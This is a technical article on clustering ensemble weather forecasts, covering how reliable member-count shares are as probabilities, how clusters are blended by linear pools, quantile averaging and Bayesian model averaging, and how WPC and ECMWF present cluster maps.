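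Kiel and Colle suggest that at short lead times the smallest cluster often consists of outliers. At long lead times the smallest cluster tended to do better than its size implied, and the largest did worse. Underdispersion would produce this pattern, as in the example of the storm's position. Kiel and Colle did not test this explanation, but it fits Zheng and co-workers' finding that each centre's ensemble was generally underdispersed from three days onward. Pooling the centres reduced the underdispersion but did not remove it. Kiel and Colle advise forecasters not to read the number of members as a probability, except perhaps at medium lead times.

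Gainford and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested two Met Office ensembles of 18 members each on UK rainfall from June to August 2023, using the displacement measure and k-medoids. For each 12-hour window, they found the cluster whose medoid was nearest to the rain on radar. If shares are reliable, a cluster with 12 of the 18 members should be nearest about two-thirds of the time.

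The results followed that rule reasonably well, especially at longer lead times and with fewer clusters. The fit was worse for very small and very large clusters, which Gainford and colleagues attribute to underdispersion. They had first tried clustering the radar with the ensemble as a 19th member, but it often ended up in a cluster by itself, which also points to too little spread. Their result therefore concerns which scenario is nearest to the real rain, and even that scenario may be far from it.

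Part of the agreement is also automatic, so the points on the graph are not independent successes. When there are two clusters, a cluster of 12 is always paired with a cluster of 6, so if clusters of 12 win 75% of the time, clusters of 6 must win the other 25%. Clusters of 9 are paired with each other, so they must win half the time whatever the forecast's quality.

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

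| | Kiel and Colle | Gainford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Winter storms on the US East Coast | Summer rain over the UK |
| Variable | Pressure, or amount of precipitation | Location of the wettest tenth of the map |
| Members | 90, from three centres | 18 at a time, from one centre |
| Clusters | Five | Two to four |
| Lead time | One to nine days | Up to about five days |
| Closest scenario | Cluster average nearest the observed weather in the clustering coordinates | Medoid with the smallest displacement from the radar |

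Lead time explains some of the disagreement. The clearest failures in the American study came at seven to nine days, which the British study did not cover. At four to six days, Kiel and Colle also found that shares for pressure were about right. Both studies found problems at the shortest lead times, when members often have not yet separated into distinct groups.

The assumption of equal likelihood is also more plausible for the British members because they come from one centre. In the American ensemble, a cluster can be large because one centre supplied more members. The definition of rainfall may matter too. Gainford and colleagues compared only where the rain fell, while Kiel and Colle's clusters also reflected amounts, and members with almost no rain could form one large group. In Kiel and Colle's eight-day forecast for a storm in November 2011, the largest precipitation cluster contained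 41 of the 90 members, and they showed little precipitation.

These differences don't settle why the two studies disagree about rainfall at four to five days, where their lead times overlap. Neither study changed the region, variable, ensemble and definition of "closest" one at a time, so their results don't show which matters most. Both samples are also limited. About 115 storms remained for pressure at long lead times, so a rank that should be closest 20% of the time would have a sampling error of roughly 4 percentage points at each lead time. The British results come from a single summer, in which neighbouring forecast windows often covered the same weather.

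In *Use of Multiensemble Track Clustering to Inform Medium-Range Tropical Cyclone Forecasts*, Kowaleski and Evans (2020) sorted tropical cyclone tracks from 153 start times in 2017 and 2018 into five clusters and measured the error of each cluster's average track four to six days ahead. Small clusters had very large errors, and the smallest had the largest. This supports giving small clusters less weight, but it doesn't show how much less. A cluster with 10% of the members can have a large average error and still be closest to the observed track 10% of the time.

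### What ECMWF's score test shows

Ferranti and Corti's CRPS comparison, in which the size-weighted scenarios lost to the full ensemble but beat equally small sets of random members, gives indirect support for weighting by size. For weighted scenarios x_c and an observed value y, the score is

CRPS = Σ_c w_c |x_c − y| − ½ Σ_c Σ_d w_c w_d |x_c − x_d|

with the shares as weights. The weighted scenarios had two advantages over the random members. The software had chosen representative forecasts and had also weighted them by size. Ferranti and Corti did not run the same scenarios with other weights, so their test can't show how much of the gain came from the shares.

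The CRPS is also fairly insensitive to small errors in the weights. Take the ten-member example with six members at 2°C and four at 12°C. If the true chance of cold is p and the forecaster gives it a weight of w, the average CRPS is

10p(1 − p) + 10(w − p)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second comes from using the wrong weight. If the true chance is 40% and the forecaster says 60%, the average score rises only from 2.4 to 2.8. An error of 5 percentage points would raise it by 0.025. A test would need many forecasts to detect such a small difference, even though the wrong weight might matter to a user deciding whether to salt a road.

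### How much a count can tell

Even if every member is equally likely to be right, a share is only an estimate of a probability. Suppose each member has a probability p of falling in a cluster. Its contribution to the count is 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p). For n independent members the variances add up to np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides the variance by n², so the standard error of the share is

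√(p(1 − p) / n)

A 20% share therefore has a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 50 members and 9 points with 18. The formula treats the cluster's boundary as fixed, but the software sets that boundary using the same members, which adds some uncertainty.

In ECMWF's example, the largest cluster's share of members is 14 percentage points more than the second's, but the standard error of that difference is about 12 points. Another ensemble run in the same way could easily have reversed their order. The second and third clusters differ by one member, or 2 points, with a standard error of about 11, so Ferranti and Corti were right to treat them as equally likely.

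Members also share errors. They may start from the same faulty estimate of the atmosphere or use the same model of clouds, and a single flaw can push many of them into the same cluster. If r is the correlation between any two members, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be if they were independent. The ensemble is then worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent members. With r = 0.1, a hundred members are worth about nine. The table shows what this does to a 20% share.

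| Members | Standard error if independent | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Standard error if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 points | 6.7 | 15 points |
| 50 | 6 points | 8.5 | 14 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 9.2 | 13 points |

The correlation of 0.1 is only illustrative. At that value, no number of members could be worth more than ten independent ones. Adding members from another centre helps more than adding them from the same one, as long as the two centres make different errors. If the correlation is 0.1 within each centre and zero between centres, WPC's hundred members are worth about 21 independent ones. Real ensembles probably fall between these two cases, because the centres use many of the same observations.

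Correlation between members matters here when it comes from shared errors. Members may also agree because the weather is easy to predict, and then their agreement is useful. To tell the two apart, forecasters need a record of how often the members agreed and were wrong, because one day's chart doesn't show why they agree.

### Picking the best cluster after the event

Lamberson and colleagues picked the best of WPC's four clusters after the event. Its wins over the centre averages therefore show that the clusters often include a good forecast, but not that a forecaster could have identified it in time. Extra clusters also make such wins more likely. If each cluster independently had a 30% chance of beating the overall mean, the best of four would beat it 76% of the time, and the best of ten 97%. Real clusters are not independent, so the exact numbers would differ, but adding clusters can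 only improve the best one's record, even if the added clusters have no skill.

A fair test chooses the cluster by a rule fixed in advance. Brill, Fracasso and Bailey (2015) ran such a test in *Applying a Divisive Clustering Algorithm to a Large Ensemble for Medium-Range Forecasting*. They used WPC's earlier method to sort 50 European and 20 American members, and the largest clusters did not outperform the European ensemble mean. The finding may not carry over to WPC's present tool, which uses a different algorithm and a larger ensemble. According to Lamberson and colleagues, the earlier method reduced the maps of pressure heights to one dimension and could miss important differences between members.

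Forecasting the largest cluster can score worse than forecasting the mean, even when the cluster's share equals its true probability. In the ten-member example, suppose cold weather has a 60% chance. A forecaster who always predicts the larger cluster's 2°C will be exactly right six times out of ten and wrong by 10°C the other four, for an average squared error of 40. Forecasting the mean of 6°C is never exactly right, but its average squared error is 24. If the score is average absolute error, the larger cluster does better, with 4.0 against 4.8 for the mean. Comparing one cluster with the mean therefore gives a result that depends on the score and doesn't test whether the cluster's share is a good probability.

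Gainford and colleagues found that larger clusters had more accurate medoids. The smallest cluster's medoid could be 50% farther from the radar observations than the largest cluster's. Cluster size was therefore a fairly good guide to which scenario would come closest, but for a single forecast, the most central member of the whole ensemble was usually slightly more accurate than the largest cluster's medoid.

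Brill and colleagues still saw some uses for clusters in a blended forecast. A forecaster might add a cluster to keep today's forecast consistent with yesterday's, or to sharpen a pattern that appears only weakly in the mean. These choices rely on evidence other than the number of members in the cluster.

Forecasters in the 2026 test did not show that they could pick the best cluster themselves. Coleman asked them to choose one height cluster for the January 2026 winter storm, although he considered this bad practice. Five days ahead, clusters 1 and 2 received seven votes each, but participants later judged cluster 3 the best overall. Three days ahead, cluster 2 received the most votes (eight) but had the largest errors in both pressure height and precipitation. One storm is too little evidence to conclude that forecasters lack this skill, but it had happened only two months earlier, so if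 some participants remembered it, the task should have been easier than a real forecast.

Even after the event, the two groups of participants disagreed about which three-day cluster had been best. Of the four clusters, cluster 1 had the most accurate heights and cluster 3 the most accurate precipitation. For the February storm, the smallest cluster gave the best six-day height forecast, with an average error of 24 metres, compared with 40 to 65 metres for the others. A forecaster who had mentioned only the larger clusters would have left out this forecast.

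### Better weights from past forecasts

Past forecasts can show how to turn shares into better probabilities. A centre would sort several years of old forecasts with its current method, then record the share of every cluster and which one came closest. If clusters with a 40% share came closest only 30% of the time, it would give such clusters less weight in future. A simple formula for the adjustment is

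w_c = s_c^a / Σ_d s_d^a

With a = 1 the weights equal the shares. A smaller a brings the weights closer together, which would suit the East Coast results at long lead times. A larger a favours the big clusters, which would suit cases where small clusters mostly contain unhelpful outliers. Gainford and colleagues' clusters typically had 8, 5, 3 and 2 members once the ensemble had separated, and the formula would give them these weights:

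| Members | a = 0.5 | a = 1 (the share) | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 44% | 54% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | 27% |
| 3 | 21% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 17% | 11% | 7% |

The centre could choose the value of a that gives the lowest Brier score on one set of past forecasts and then test it on another. It should also compare the result with equal weights, the baseline Kiel and Colle used for their Brier scores. If neither shares nor adjusted shares score better than equal weights, the member counts haven't improved the probabilities. The best a would probably differ by lead time and variable, but estimating it separately for each leaves fewer past forecasts per estimate.

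The weights v_m for the different centres can come from past performance in the same way, and Bayesian model averaging is a formal method for learning them. Kiel and Colle suggest training a machine-learning model to predict which scenario will be closest to what happens. That would test whether anything besides the number of members helps to identify that scenario.

Another approach is to correct the members before clustering them. Coleman expects that clusters from a calibrated ensemble would, in theory, avoid misleading shares. WPC's precipitation clusters already use members that the National Weather Service has statistically adjusted, but the European members for the Boston snowstorm were still too close together. Correcting a model's usual bias in rainfall amounts doesn't necessarily correct its spread on a particular day.

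Past reliability is also a weaker guide when the ensemble changes. Adding members from machine-learned ensembles such as ECMWF's AIFS ENS could change it considerably, but published descriptions of cluster products give no sign that this has happened yet. Slides by Levin (2025) list only the usual Canadian, European and American members, and Coleman described the same combination in 2026. ECMWF's user guide describes its weather scenarios as clusters of medium-range ensemble output.

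If WPC added 50 machine-learned members to its hundred and 35 of them joined a cluster that already had 40, the cluster's share would rise from 40% to 50%. Its probability should rise that much only if the new members are accurate and make different errors from the old ones, and WPC would need a new record of forecasts to find out.

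## How clusters are blended and how their disagreement is measured

Once the clusters have weights, the forecaster can combine them into one forecast. Suppose a front will be close to a town tomorrow and the ensemble members differ on when it will pass. The maximum temperature will be about 2°C if the front arrives early and about 17°C if it stalls.

| Cluster | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation |
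|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.6 | 2°C | 1°C |
| Warm | 0.4 | 17°C | 3°C |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the temperatures within each cluster follow a bell curve.

### The linear pool

The most common rule is the linear pool, a weighted average of probability distributions. If F_k(x) is the probability that the temperature will be x or less in cluster k, the blend is

F(x) = Σ_k w_k F_k(x)

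For example, a maximum of 15°C or less is practically certain in the cold cluster and has a 25% chance in the warm one. The blended probability is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 25% = 70%.

This is the ordinary rule for adding up probabilities when exactly one of several scenarios must occur. It is exact if the scenarios cover every possibility, the weights are right, and each cluster correctly describes the temperature when its scenario occurs.

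The mean of the blend is the weighted average of the cluster means:

m = Σ_k w_k m_k = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 17 = 8°C

The variance takes one more step. Let T be tomorrow's temperature. Within cluster k, its distance from the overall mean has two parts:

T − m = (T − m_k) + (m_k − m)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because T lies above and below its own cluster's mean by equal amounts on average. If s_k is the standard deviation within cluster k, the average squared distance in that cluster is therefore s_k² + (m_k − m)². Weighting the clusters gives

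σ² = Σ_k w_k s_k² + Σ_k w_k (m_k − m)²

The first sum is the variance within clusters. The second is the between-cluster variance, which comes from clusters having different averages.

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within clusters | 0.6 × 1² + 0.4 × 3² | 4.2 |
| Between clusters | 0.6 × (2 − 8)² + 0.4 × (17 − 8)² | 54.0 |
| Total | | 58.2 |

The standard deviation of the blend is √58.2, or 7.6°C. Differences between the clusters account for 93% of the variance, so almost all the uncertainty is about which scenario will occur.

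With two clusters, the between-cluster variance can also be written as w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)², so the total spread depends little on the exact weights. If the forecaster gave the cold cluster 50% instead of 60%, the mean would rise from 8 to 9.5°C, but the standard deviation would rise only from 7.6 to 7.8°C.

A high between-cluster share of the variance, like a high value of ECMWF's ratio r, doesn't prove that there are separate peaks. If k-means split a single bell curve into two clusters, 64% of the variance would lie between them, and with four clusters, 88% would. The baseline for the 93% in the front example is therefore 64%, not zero. WPC groups members by pressure height, so the between-cluster share of temperature variance can be much lower.

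The share also depends on how the forecaster measures uncertainty. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that the same split into an average part and a disagreement part works for a family of scores that includes the CRPS. The split then replaces variance with the score that a distribution would get on average if it were correct. For the front, this score is 4.1 for the blend and 1.0 for the average cluster. Disagreement accounts for the remaining 3.1, or 75% of the total. Variance gives a higher share because it squares the large distance between the clusters.

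### What the mean and standard deviation leave out

A user who receives only "8°C, standard deviation 7.6" may picture a bell curve centred on 8°C. That curve gives a 31% chance of a temperature between 5 and 11°C, but the linear pool gives about 1%, because that range lies at least three standard deviations above the cold cluster's mean and at least two below the warm cluster's. Someone deciding whether to salt a road would want the linear pool's 59% chance of a maximum below 4°C rather than the bell curve's 30%.

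The mean is still useful for some purposes. It has the smallest expected squared error of any single number, and the decomposition shows how much it gains. For any temperature y that occurs,

Σ_k w_k (y − m_k)² = (y − m)² + Σ_k w_k (m_k − m)²

The left side is the average squared error of the cluster means, and the last term is the between-cluster variance. If the temperature turns out to be 2°C, the cluster means have an average squared error of 90 and the blend has a squared error of 36. If it turns out to be 17°C, the figures are 135 and 81. The difference is 54 in both cases. Krüger proves that the linear pool's advantage in CRPS over the average of its components also doesn't depend on the outcome. The pool can still do worse than its best component, as it does in both of these cases, where one cluster mean has no error.

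### Averaging quantiles and multiplying densities

A quantile is the temperature that the outcome has a given chance of staying below. Instead of averaging probabilities at each temperature, a forecaster can average temperatures at each probability:

Q(u) = Σ_k w_k Q_k(u)

where Q_k(u) is the temperature with a probability u of not being exceeded in cluster k. The two medians, 2 and 17°C, average to 8°C. The 90th percentiles, 3.3 and 20.8°C, average to 10.3°C. The result for the whole range is a single bell curve with a mean of 8°C and a standard deviation of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8°C. The distance between the clusters moves its centre but adds nothing to its width.

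The logarithmic pool multiplies the clusters' probability densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1:

f(x) ∝ Π_k f_k(x)^(w_k)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum. For bell curves, the result is another bell curve with

1/s² = Σ_k w_k / s_k² and m = s² Σ_k w_k m_k / s_k²

Here 1/s² is 0.6/1 + 0.4/9 = 0.644, so the standard deviation is 1.2°C. The mean is 3.0°C, far closer to the cold cluster than to the warm one. The cold cluster has 1.5 times the weight of the warm one and a ninth of its variance, so it counts 13.5 times as much toward the mean.

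The table compares the results. Its last column gives the average CRPS if the clusters and their weights are correct.

| Blend | Mean | Standard deviation | Below 4°C | 5 to 11°C | Above 15°C | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 8.0°C | 7.6°C | 59% | 1% | 30% | 4.1 |
| Bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation | 8.0°C | 7.6°C | 30% | 31% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Quantile average | 8.0°C | 1.8°C | 1% | 90% | Under 0.1% | 6.2 |
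| Logarithmic pool | 3.0°C | 1.2°C | 78% | 6% | Under 0.1% | 5.8 |

The linear pool has the best result in this column because the column is calculated as if the linear pool were the true distribution. The size of the gaps is more informative than the ranking. The quantile average puts 90% of its probability on temperatures that almost never occur, and both it and the logarithmic pool give almost no probability to the warm afternoon, which has a 30% chance.

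### Scenarios and opinions

The quantile average looks absurd in these results, but there is good evidence for using it to combine forecasts from experts or separate models. Those forecasters usually give a forecast that should already allow for every possibility, including being wrong about the front. A cluster describes only what will happen if its scenario occurs, so its standard deviation of 1°C doesn't account for the chance that the front stalls.

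For forecasts of that kind, the linear pool is too wide. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of different reliable probability forecasts is unreliable. Averaging doesn't make full use of the evidence behind the forecasts. Suppose rain has a 50% chance in general, and two forecasters each have separate evidence that raises it to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether it rains, the combined odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%.

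Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through the cumulative beta distribution, a curve whose two parameters are fitted to past forecasts. With both parameters set to 2, for example, the curve would raise 70% to 78% and lower 30% to 22%.

For forecasts of quantities, Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, work out how much too wide the pool is. Let W be the average variance that the forecasters state and D their average disagreement, the same quantity as the between-cluster variance. Suppose each forecaster's stated variance matches that forecaster's squared error in the long run. Then W is also the average squared error of the individual forecasts. By the identity above, the squared error of their mean is smaller by the amount of disagreement:

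actual squared error of the mean = W − D

The linear pool has a variance of W + D, which is too large by 2D because disagreement makes the mean more accurate but increases the pool's variance.

Knüppel and Krüger illustrate this with an outcome that is the sum of two signals and some noise, all independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One forecaster sees only the first signal and the other only the second, so each correctly states a variance of 2. The average of their two forecasts has a mean squared error of 1.5, but the equally weighted linear pool has a variance of 2.5. Averaging their quantiles gives a variance of 2, which is closer but still too large. Someone who saw both signals could add them and be left with a variance of 1, which no rule for averaging the two distributions can achieve.

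Applying the same formula to the front gives 4.2 − 54 = −49.8, and a squared error can't be negative. The two clusters therefore can't be typical forecasts from two experts who judge their own errors correctly. They make sense only as conditional forecasts, for which the linear pool's extra width is needed. Knüppel and Krüger propose a "centred" pool, which moves every component to the common mean before averaging and so removes disagreement from the variance. It did better than the ordinary pool in their inflation forecasts. For the front, it would be as misleading as the quantile average, with a similar peak at 8°C and a standard deviation of 2.0°C.

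The linear pool can also suit overconfident people's opinions, because their ranges are too narrow and the width it adds helps to correct them. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, give this as one reason the linear pool has worked so well in practice despite its theoretical faults.

Tests of quantile averaging on real forecasts have given conflicting results. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, used economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. The average quantile forecast always had a lower variance than the average probability forecast, and it performed better whether the average probability forecast was overconfident or underconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, tested whether combined ranges were statistically accurate, using 49 studies in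 which experts gave ranges for uncertain quantities.

| Combination | Studies that reject accuracy at the 5% level | At the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 28 of 49 | 15 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2 | 1 |
| Linear pool, weights based on performance | 3 | 1 |

Even a perfectly accurate method would fail the 5% test in two or three studies out of 49, so both linear pools did about as well as possible. The quantile average gave the narrowest forecasts, which were often too narrow.

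The two results are compatible. A test of statistical accuracy checks reliability, and a very wide forecast can pass it. A score also rewards narrow forecasts, so the quantile average can score better and still fail the reliability test. The forecasters also differ. Economists in a regular survey follow the same data and forecast the same quantities every quarter, so their distributions tend to overlap. Averaging quantiles is easiest to defend in that situation, where the distributions describe the same outcome, each has a single peak, and their positions and widths differ moderately. When experts are overconfident and far apart, the quantile average is about as narrow as their individual forecasts and may be centered on a value that none of them believes.

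Krüger proves that the quantile average is generally not reliable, even when all its components are. He argues for the linear pool because it is the distribution with the smallest average distance from its components, as measured by the CRPS. The logarithmic pool has a similar property under a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. This pool is defensible when every component has real evidence about the same quantity and a narrow distribution reflects better evidence. But because the pool multiplies densities, a single component with a density close to zero brings the product close to zero. The cold cluster therefore nearly rules out the warm afternoon, although its narrow distribution is not evidence against the front stalling.

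A median is no safer for combining clusters. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each value, and finds it better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. With two clusters weighted 0.6 and 0.4, a weighted median would return the cold cluster's distribution and ignore the other cluster.

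### How weather centres make their blends

WPC forecasters have been weighting models by hand since 2004. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, describe how they did it in 2012 for forecasts three to seven days ahead. The software first corrected each model's recent bias. Every day it updated its estimate as

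new bias = 0.98 × old bias + 0.02 × latest error

and subtracted the result from the forecast. It also adjusted the maps to a five-kilometre grid. The forecasters then used a graphical tool to choose weights for individual models and ensembles. They could edit the blended temperatures at 448 places, and the software spread their changes across the map.

This procedure averages values to produce one number for each place. The number is meant to be the most likely weather, but for the front a weighted average would be 8°C, which is very unlikely. A forecaster who noticed the split could give one side all the weight or edit the result by hand.

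Forecasters improved on some automated forecasts but not others. When they changed an automated American temperature forecast by more than about 4.4°C, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by nearly 15% on average. Their temperature forecasts were also more accurate than those of every uncorrected international model in 2012. But five to seven days ahead, the European ensemble mean with automatic bias correction was more accurate than the forecasters. Novak and colleagues caution that they tested only the accuracy of single-valued forecasts for two weather elements.

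For rain, WPC had an automated blend that used disagreement to decide how much detail to show. It computed one average from all the available forecasts, m_all, and another from a few detailed models, m_detailed. At each grid point the first step was

blend = v × m_all + (1 − v) × m_detailed

where v was the spread divided by the mean, rescaled so that its largest value on the map was 1. Where the forecasts disagreed, the map became smoother, and where they agreed it kept the fine detail. Later steps corrected the amounts and allowed for mountains. In 2012 this product was about as accurate as the forecasters at predicting an inch of rain in a day. Smoothing is a sensible response to small differences in position. If two clusters put a storm in different states, though, it produces light rain in both.

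The National Weather Service now automates much of this work in its National Blend of Models, which combines corrected output from American and foreign models into one set of forecasts for the whole country. Local offices use it as a starting point. The blend includes probabilities as well as single values, and the probabilities can show a split that a single temperature does not show.

Unequal weights may not improve an average much. Greybush, Haupt and Young, in *The Regime Dependence of Optimally Weighted Ensemble Model Consensus Forecasts*, tested them on a year of two-day temperature forecasts for Portland, Oregon, from an eight-member ensemble. They weighted each member by the inverse of its recent average error:

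a_i = (1/e_i) / Σ_j (1/e_j)

This reduced the error of the average by only 1.4% compared with equal weights, or around 0.03°C on an error of about 2.2°C. Letting the weights depend on the day's weather pattern raised the gain to about 6%. That figure is probably optimistic, because Greybush and colleagues used the pattern that occurred, which a forecaster would have to predict. They also call for tests at other places and over longer periods. According to Krüger, equal weights are best when the forecasts are equally accurate on average and every pair differs by the same average amount.

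### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging learns the weights and the widths together. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, introduced it to weather forecasting because ensembles tend to be underdispersed. For temperature, the forecast density is

g(x) = Σ_i w_i N(x; a_i + b_i f_i, σ²)

where f_i is member i's forecast and N is a bell curve. The constants a_i and b_i correct the member's usual bias. The software chooses the weights and σ that give the highest probability to the temperatures observed in past cases. For each new forecast, it centres a bell curve on every corrected member and adds up the curves in proportion to their weights.

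The result is a linear pool, but it avoids the excess width. When a forecaster fits each member's curve separately, that curve already covers all of the member's errors, and pooling the curves then adds the disagreement between members. Bayesian model averaging fits σ with the disagreement already in the blend, so σ covers only the remaining error.

Gneiting and Ranjan compared the two approaches on two-day-ahead forecasts of maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. They used eight forecasts driven by different centres' data, fitted the methods to 500 days and tested them on 559 later days. Each score below is the average logarithm of the probability density at the observed temperature, so higher is better.

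| Method | Typical standard deviation | Score on the test days |
|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 2.00°C | −2.041 |
| Linear pool of separately fitted members | 2.15°C | −2.010 |
| The same pool with each curve narrowed | 1.79°C | −1.961 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.80°C | −1.963 |

The ordinary linear pool beat every member despite being too wide. Narrowing each member's curve to 77% of its original width improved the pool further and gave almost the same forecasts as Bayesian model averaging. The members' curves were already slightly too wide on the test days, so pooling caused only part of the excess width.

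For the front, the same correction would lower the standard deviation only from 7.6 to 7.5°C. Narrowing both clusters to 77% of their width reduces the variance within them from 4.2 to 2.5°C² but leaves the variance between them at 54°C².

In the Seattle test, Bayesian model averaging gave one American member a weight of 30% and another a weight of zero. Both came from the same centre and made similar errors, so the weaker one added little, though it had some value on its own. A member's weight therefore measures what it contributes to the blend, based on its long-term record. If the members with high weights predict an early front on a particular day, the cold scenario receives the sum of their weights, even if the forecaster has reasons to expect the front to stall.

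### Building a forecast from chosen clusters

In *The Use of Multi-Model Ensemble Clustering*, Lamberson, Bodner and colleagues describe a WPC experiment with forecasts for days 8 to 10. Forecasters traditionally blended the means of the American, Canadian and European ensembles, but in the experiment they could look at the clusters and blend the ones they preferred. The paper describes the result as more tailored and "potentially more accurate", but gives no scores to support the second claim. Forecasters who picked a favourite cluster in WPC's 2026 test did poorly, which is a reason to doubt it.

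Leaving out a cluster means setting its weight to zero. If a forecaster drops the warm cluster, the forecast becomes 2°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. This forecast looks much more certain, even though the ensemble contains no new information. If the original weights were right, it will be about 15°C too low on four out of ten such days.

A forecaster can also add a cluster to a blend that already includes all the members, as Brill and colleagues suggest for some cases. They mention continuity with the previous forecast, the trend in recent model runs, and the views of other forecasters as considerations.

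Adding a cluster counts its members twice, so it amounts to a change of weights. If the forecaster mixes 80% of the original blend with 20% of the warm cluster, the warm scenario's weight becomes

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52

and the mean rises from 8 to 9.8°C. A small nudge has made the warm scenario the more likely one. Evidence that the front is slowing in each new run might justify that. Wanting to match yesterday's forecast doesn't, because it gives no information about the temperature, although users may value a forecast that doesn't jump about.

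### Why disagreement is not uncertainty

The between-cluster variance measures how far forecasts differ from one another. This doesn't always match their uncertainty, which is how far they may be from the truth. The economists Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros drew this distinction in 1987, using a survey that asked forecasters for probabilities as well as single figures. Forecasters may give similar single figures while each is very unsure, or different ones while each is confident.

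Errors that all the forecasts share make the problem worse. Write the error of forecast i as

e_i = c + u_i

where c is the same for every forecast and u_i belongs to that forecast alone. If the two parts are independent, the expected squared error of one forecast is the variance of c plus the variance of u_i. Comparing the forecasts with each other reveals only the second part, since c cancels when one subtracts one forecast from another. Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng made a similar argument about economic forecasts in 2010. In their account, uncertainty is disagreement plus the variance of future shocks that affect everyone, so disagreement is a better guide in stable times than in turbulent ones.

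If 50 ensemble members have individual errors of about 1°C and a shared error of about 3°C, their spread is about 1°C, but their mean typically misses by about 3°C.

Shared error matters most when the members agree. On the day of the front, an additional shared error of 3°C would raise the standard deviation only from 7.6 to 8.2°C. On a day when all the members are in the cold cluster, the same error would raise it from 1 to 3.2°C. A forecaster who relies on disagreement alone will therefore be most overconfident on days when the members agree.

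Disagreement can also fail to show which forecasts are riskier. In Knüppel and Krüger's example with two signals, the forecasters disagree more when the signals differ more, but the equally weighted average of their forecasts is just as accurate when they disagree widely as when they closely agree. Knüppel and Krüger show that disagreement and squared error can be uncorrelated in more general cases, if the forecasts and the outcome are jointly normal, the forecasts are unbiased, and the weights minimise the error of the mean.

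Weather ensembles usually do better than this, because their members separate faster when the atmosphere is less predictable. Raftery and colleagues note that ensemble spread often correlates with error even though it is too small on average. The spread can therefore help rank days by certainty, but forecasters need past errors to judge how large the uncertainty is. In Bayesian model averaging, σ comes from those past errors, so unlike the between-cluster variance, it includes mistakes that all the members made together.

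## How forecasters write up a clustered forecast

Once forecasters have scenarios, weights and a blend, they have to explain them to people who weren't involved in the work. Weather centres publish the clusters as maps, mainly for other forecasters. Forecasters then write a technical discussion and turn it into short messages for the public and emergency managers. Information about how the scenarios differ can be lost at each stage.

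### Cluster maps

For each day from three to nine days ahead, WPC's page shows five maps, one for each of the four clusters and one for the mean of all members. Contour lines show the average forecast in the cluster. Text above each map gives the number and percentage of members from the Canadian, American and European ensembles, so a forecaster can see whether a scenario comes mostly from one centre.

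Shading shows how each cluster differs from the overall mean. Lamberson and colleagues chose this design so that forecasters could quickly see what set a scenario apart, but it is easy to misread. Brown on the rainfall maps means only that a cluster has less rain than the overall mean. If the mean is three inches and the cluster has two, the map is brown over a place that may flood. Rutz and colleagues warn users about this. For pressure heights, the page also offers a version showing differences from the normal climate.

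The average map can hide large differences within a cluster. Coleman reports that forecasters in the Weather Prediction Center's spring 2026 test found temperature spreads of 8 to 10°F inside some clusters and, in some places, two separate peaks within one cluster. The center's page for the test, *2026 Ensemble Clustering and Sensitivity Analysis Testbed* (2026), also has maps of rainfall percentiles for each cluster.

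ECMWF's page has a row of maps for each cluster, with columns for the beginning, middle and end of the time window. Each row follows the cluster's most central member from day to day. The heading gives that member's number and the size of its cluster. A coloured frame around each map shows which of four recurrent patterns over the Atlantic and Europe it most resembles. According to ECMWF's user guide, the frames help readers spot a change from one pattern to another.

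### The forecast of 2 February 2011

Ferranti and Corti use the forecast of 2 February 2011 to show how the frames work. Its patterns include the two phases of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a seesaw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores. Westerly winds across the Atlantic are strong in the positive phase and weak in the negative phase. The third pattern is blocking, in which a slow-moving area of high pressure diverts the westerlies.

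| Cluster | Members | Share | Pattern on 7 February | Pattern on 9 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 43% | Positive NAO | Positive NAO |
| 2 | 15 | 29% | Positive NAO | Negative NAO |
| 3 | 14 | 27% | Positive NAO | Blocking |

A forecaster who described only the largest cluster would write that the westerly flow will continue, even though 29 of the 51 members (57%) belong to clusters in which it breaks down. Ferranti and Corti report both that the most common scenario is no change and that a change is more likely than not. Both statements are correct because the first compares the clusters one by one, and the second compares the largest cluster with all the others combined.

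The two can conflict whenever the largest cluster has fewer than half the members. This is common because the largest of WPC's four clusters typically has about a third of them.

Whether to add the percentages for the smaller clusters together depends on what the user needs to know. A power company worried about weak winds over the Atlantic would add those for clusters 2 and 3. Someone who wants to know whether high pressure will settle over the United Kingdom needs only the 27% for cluster 3.

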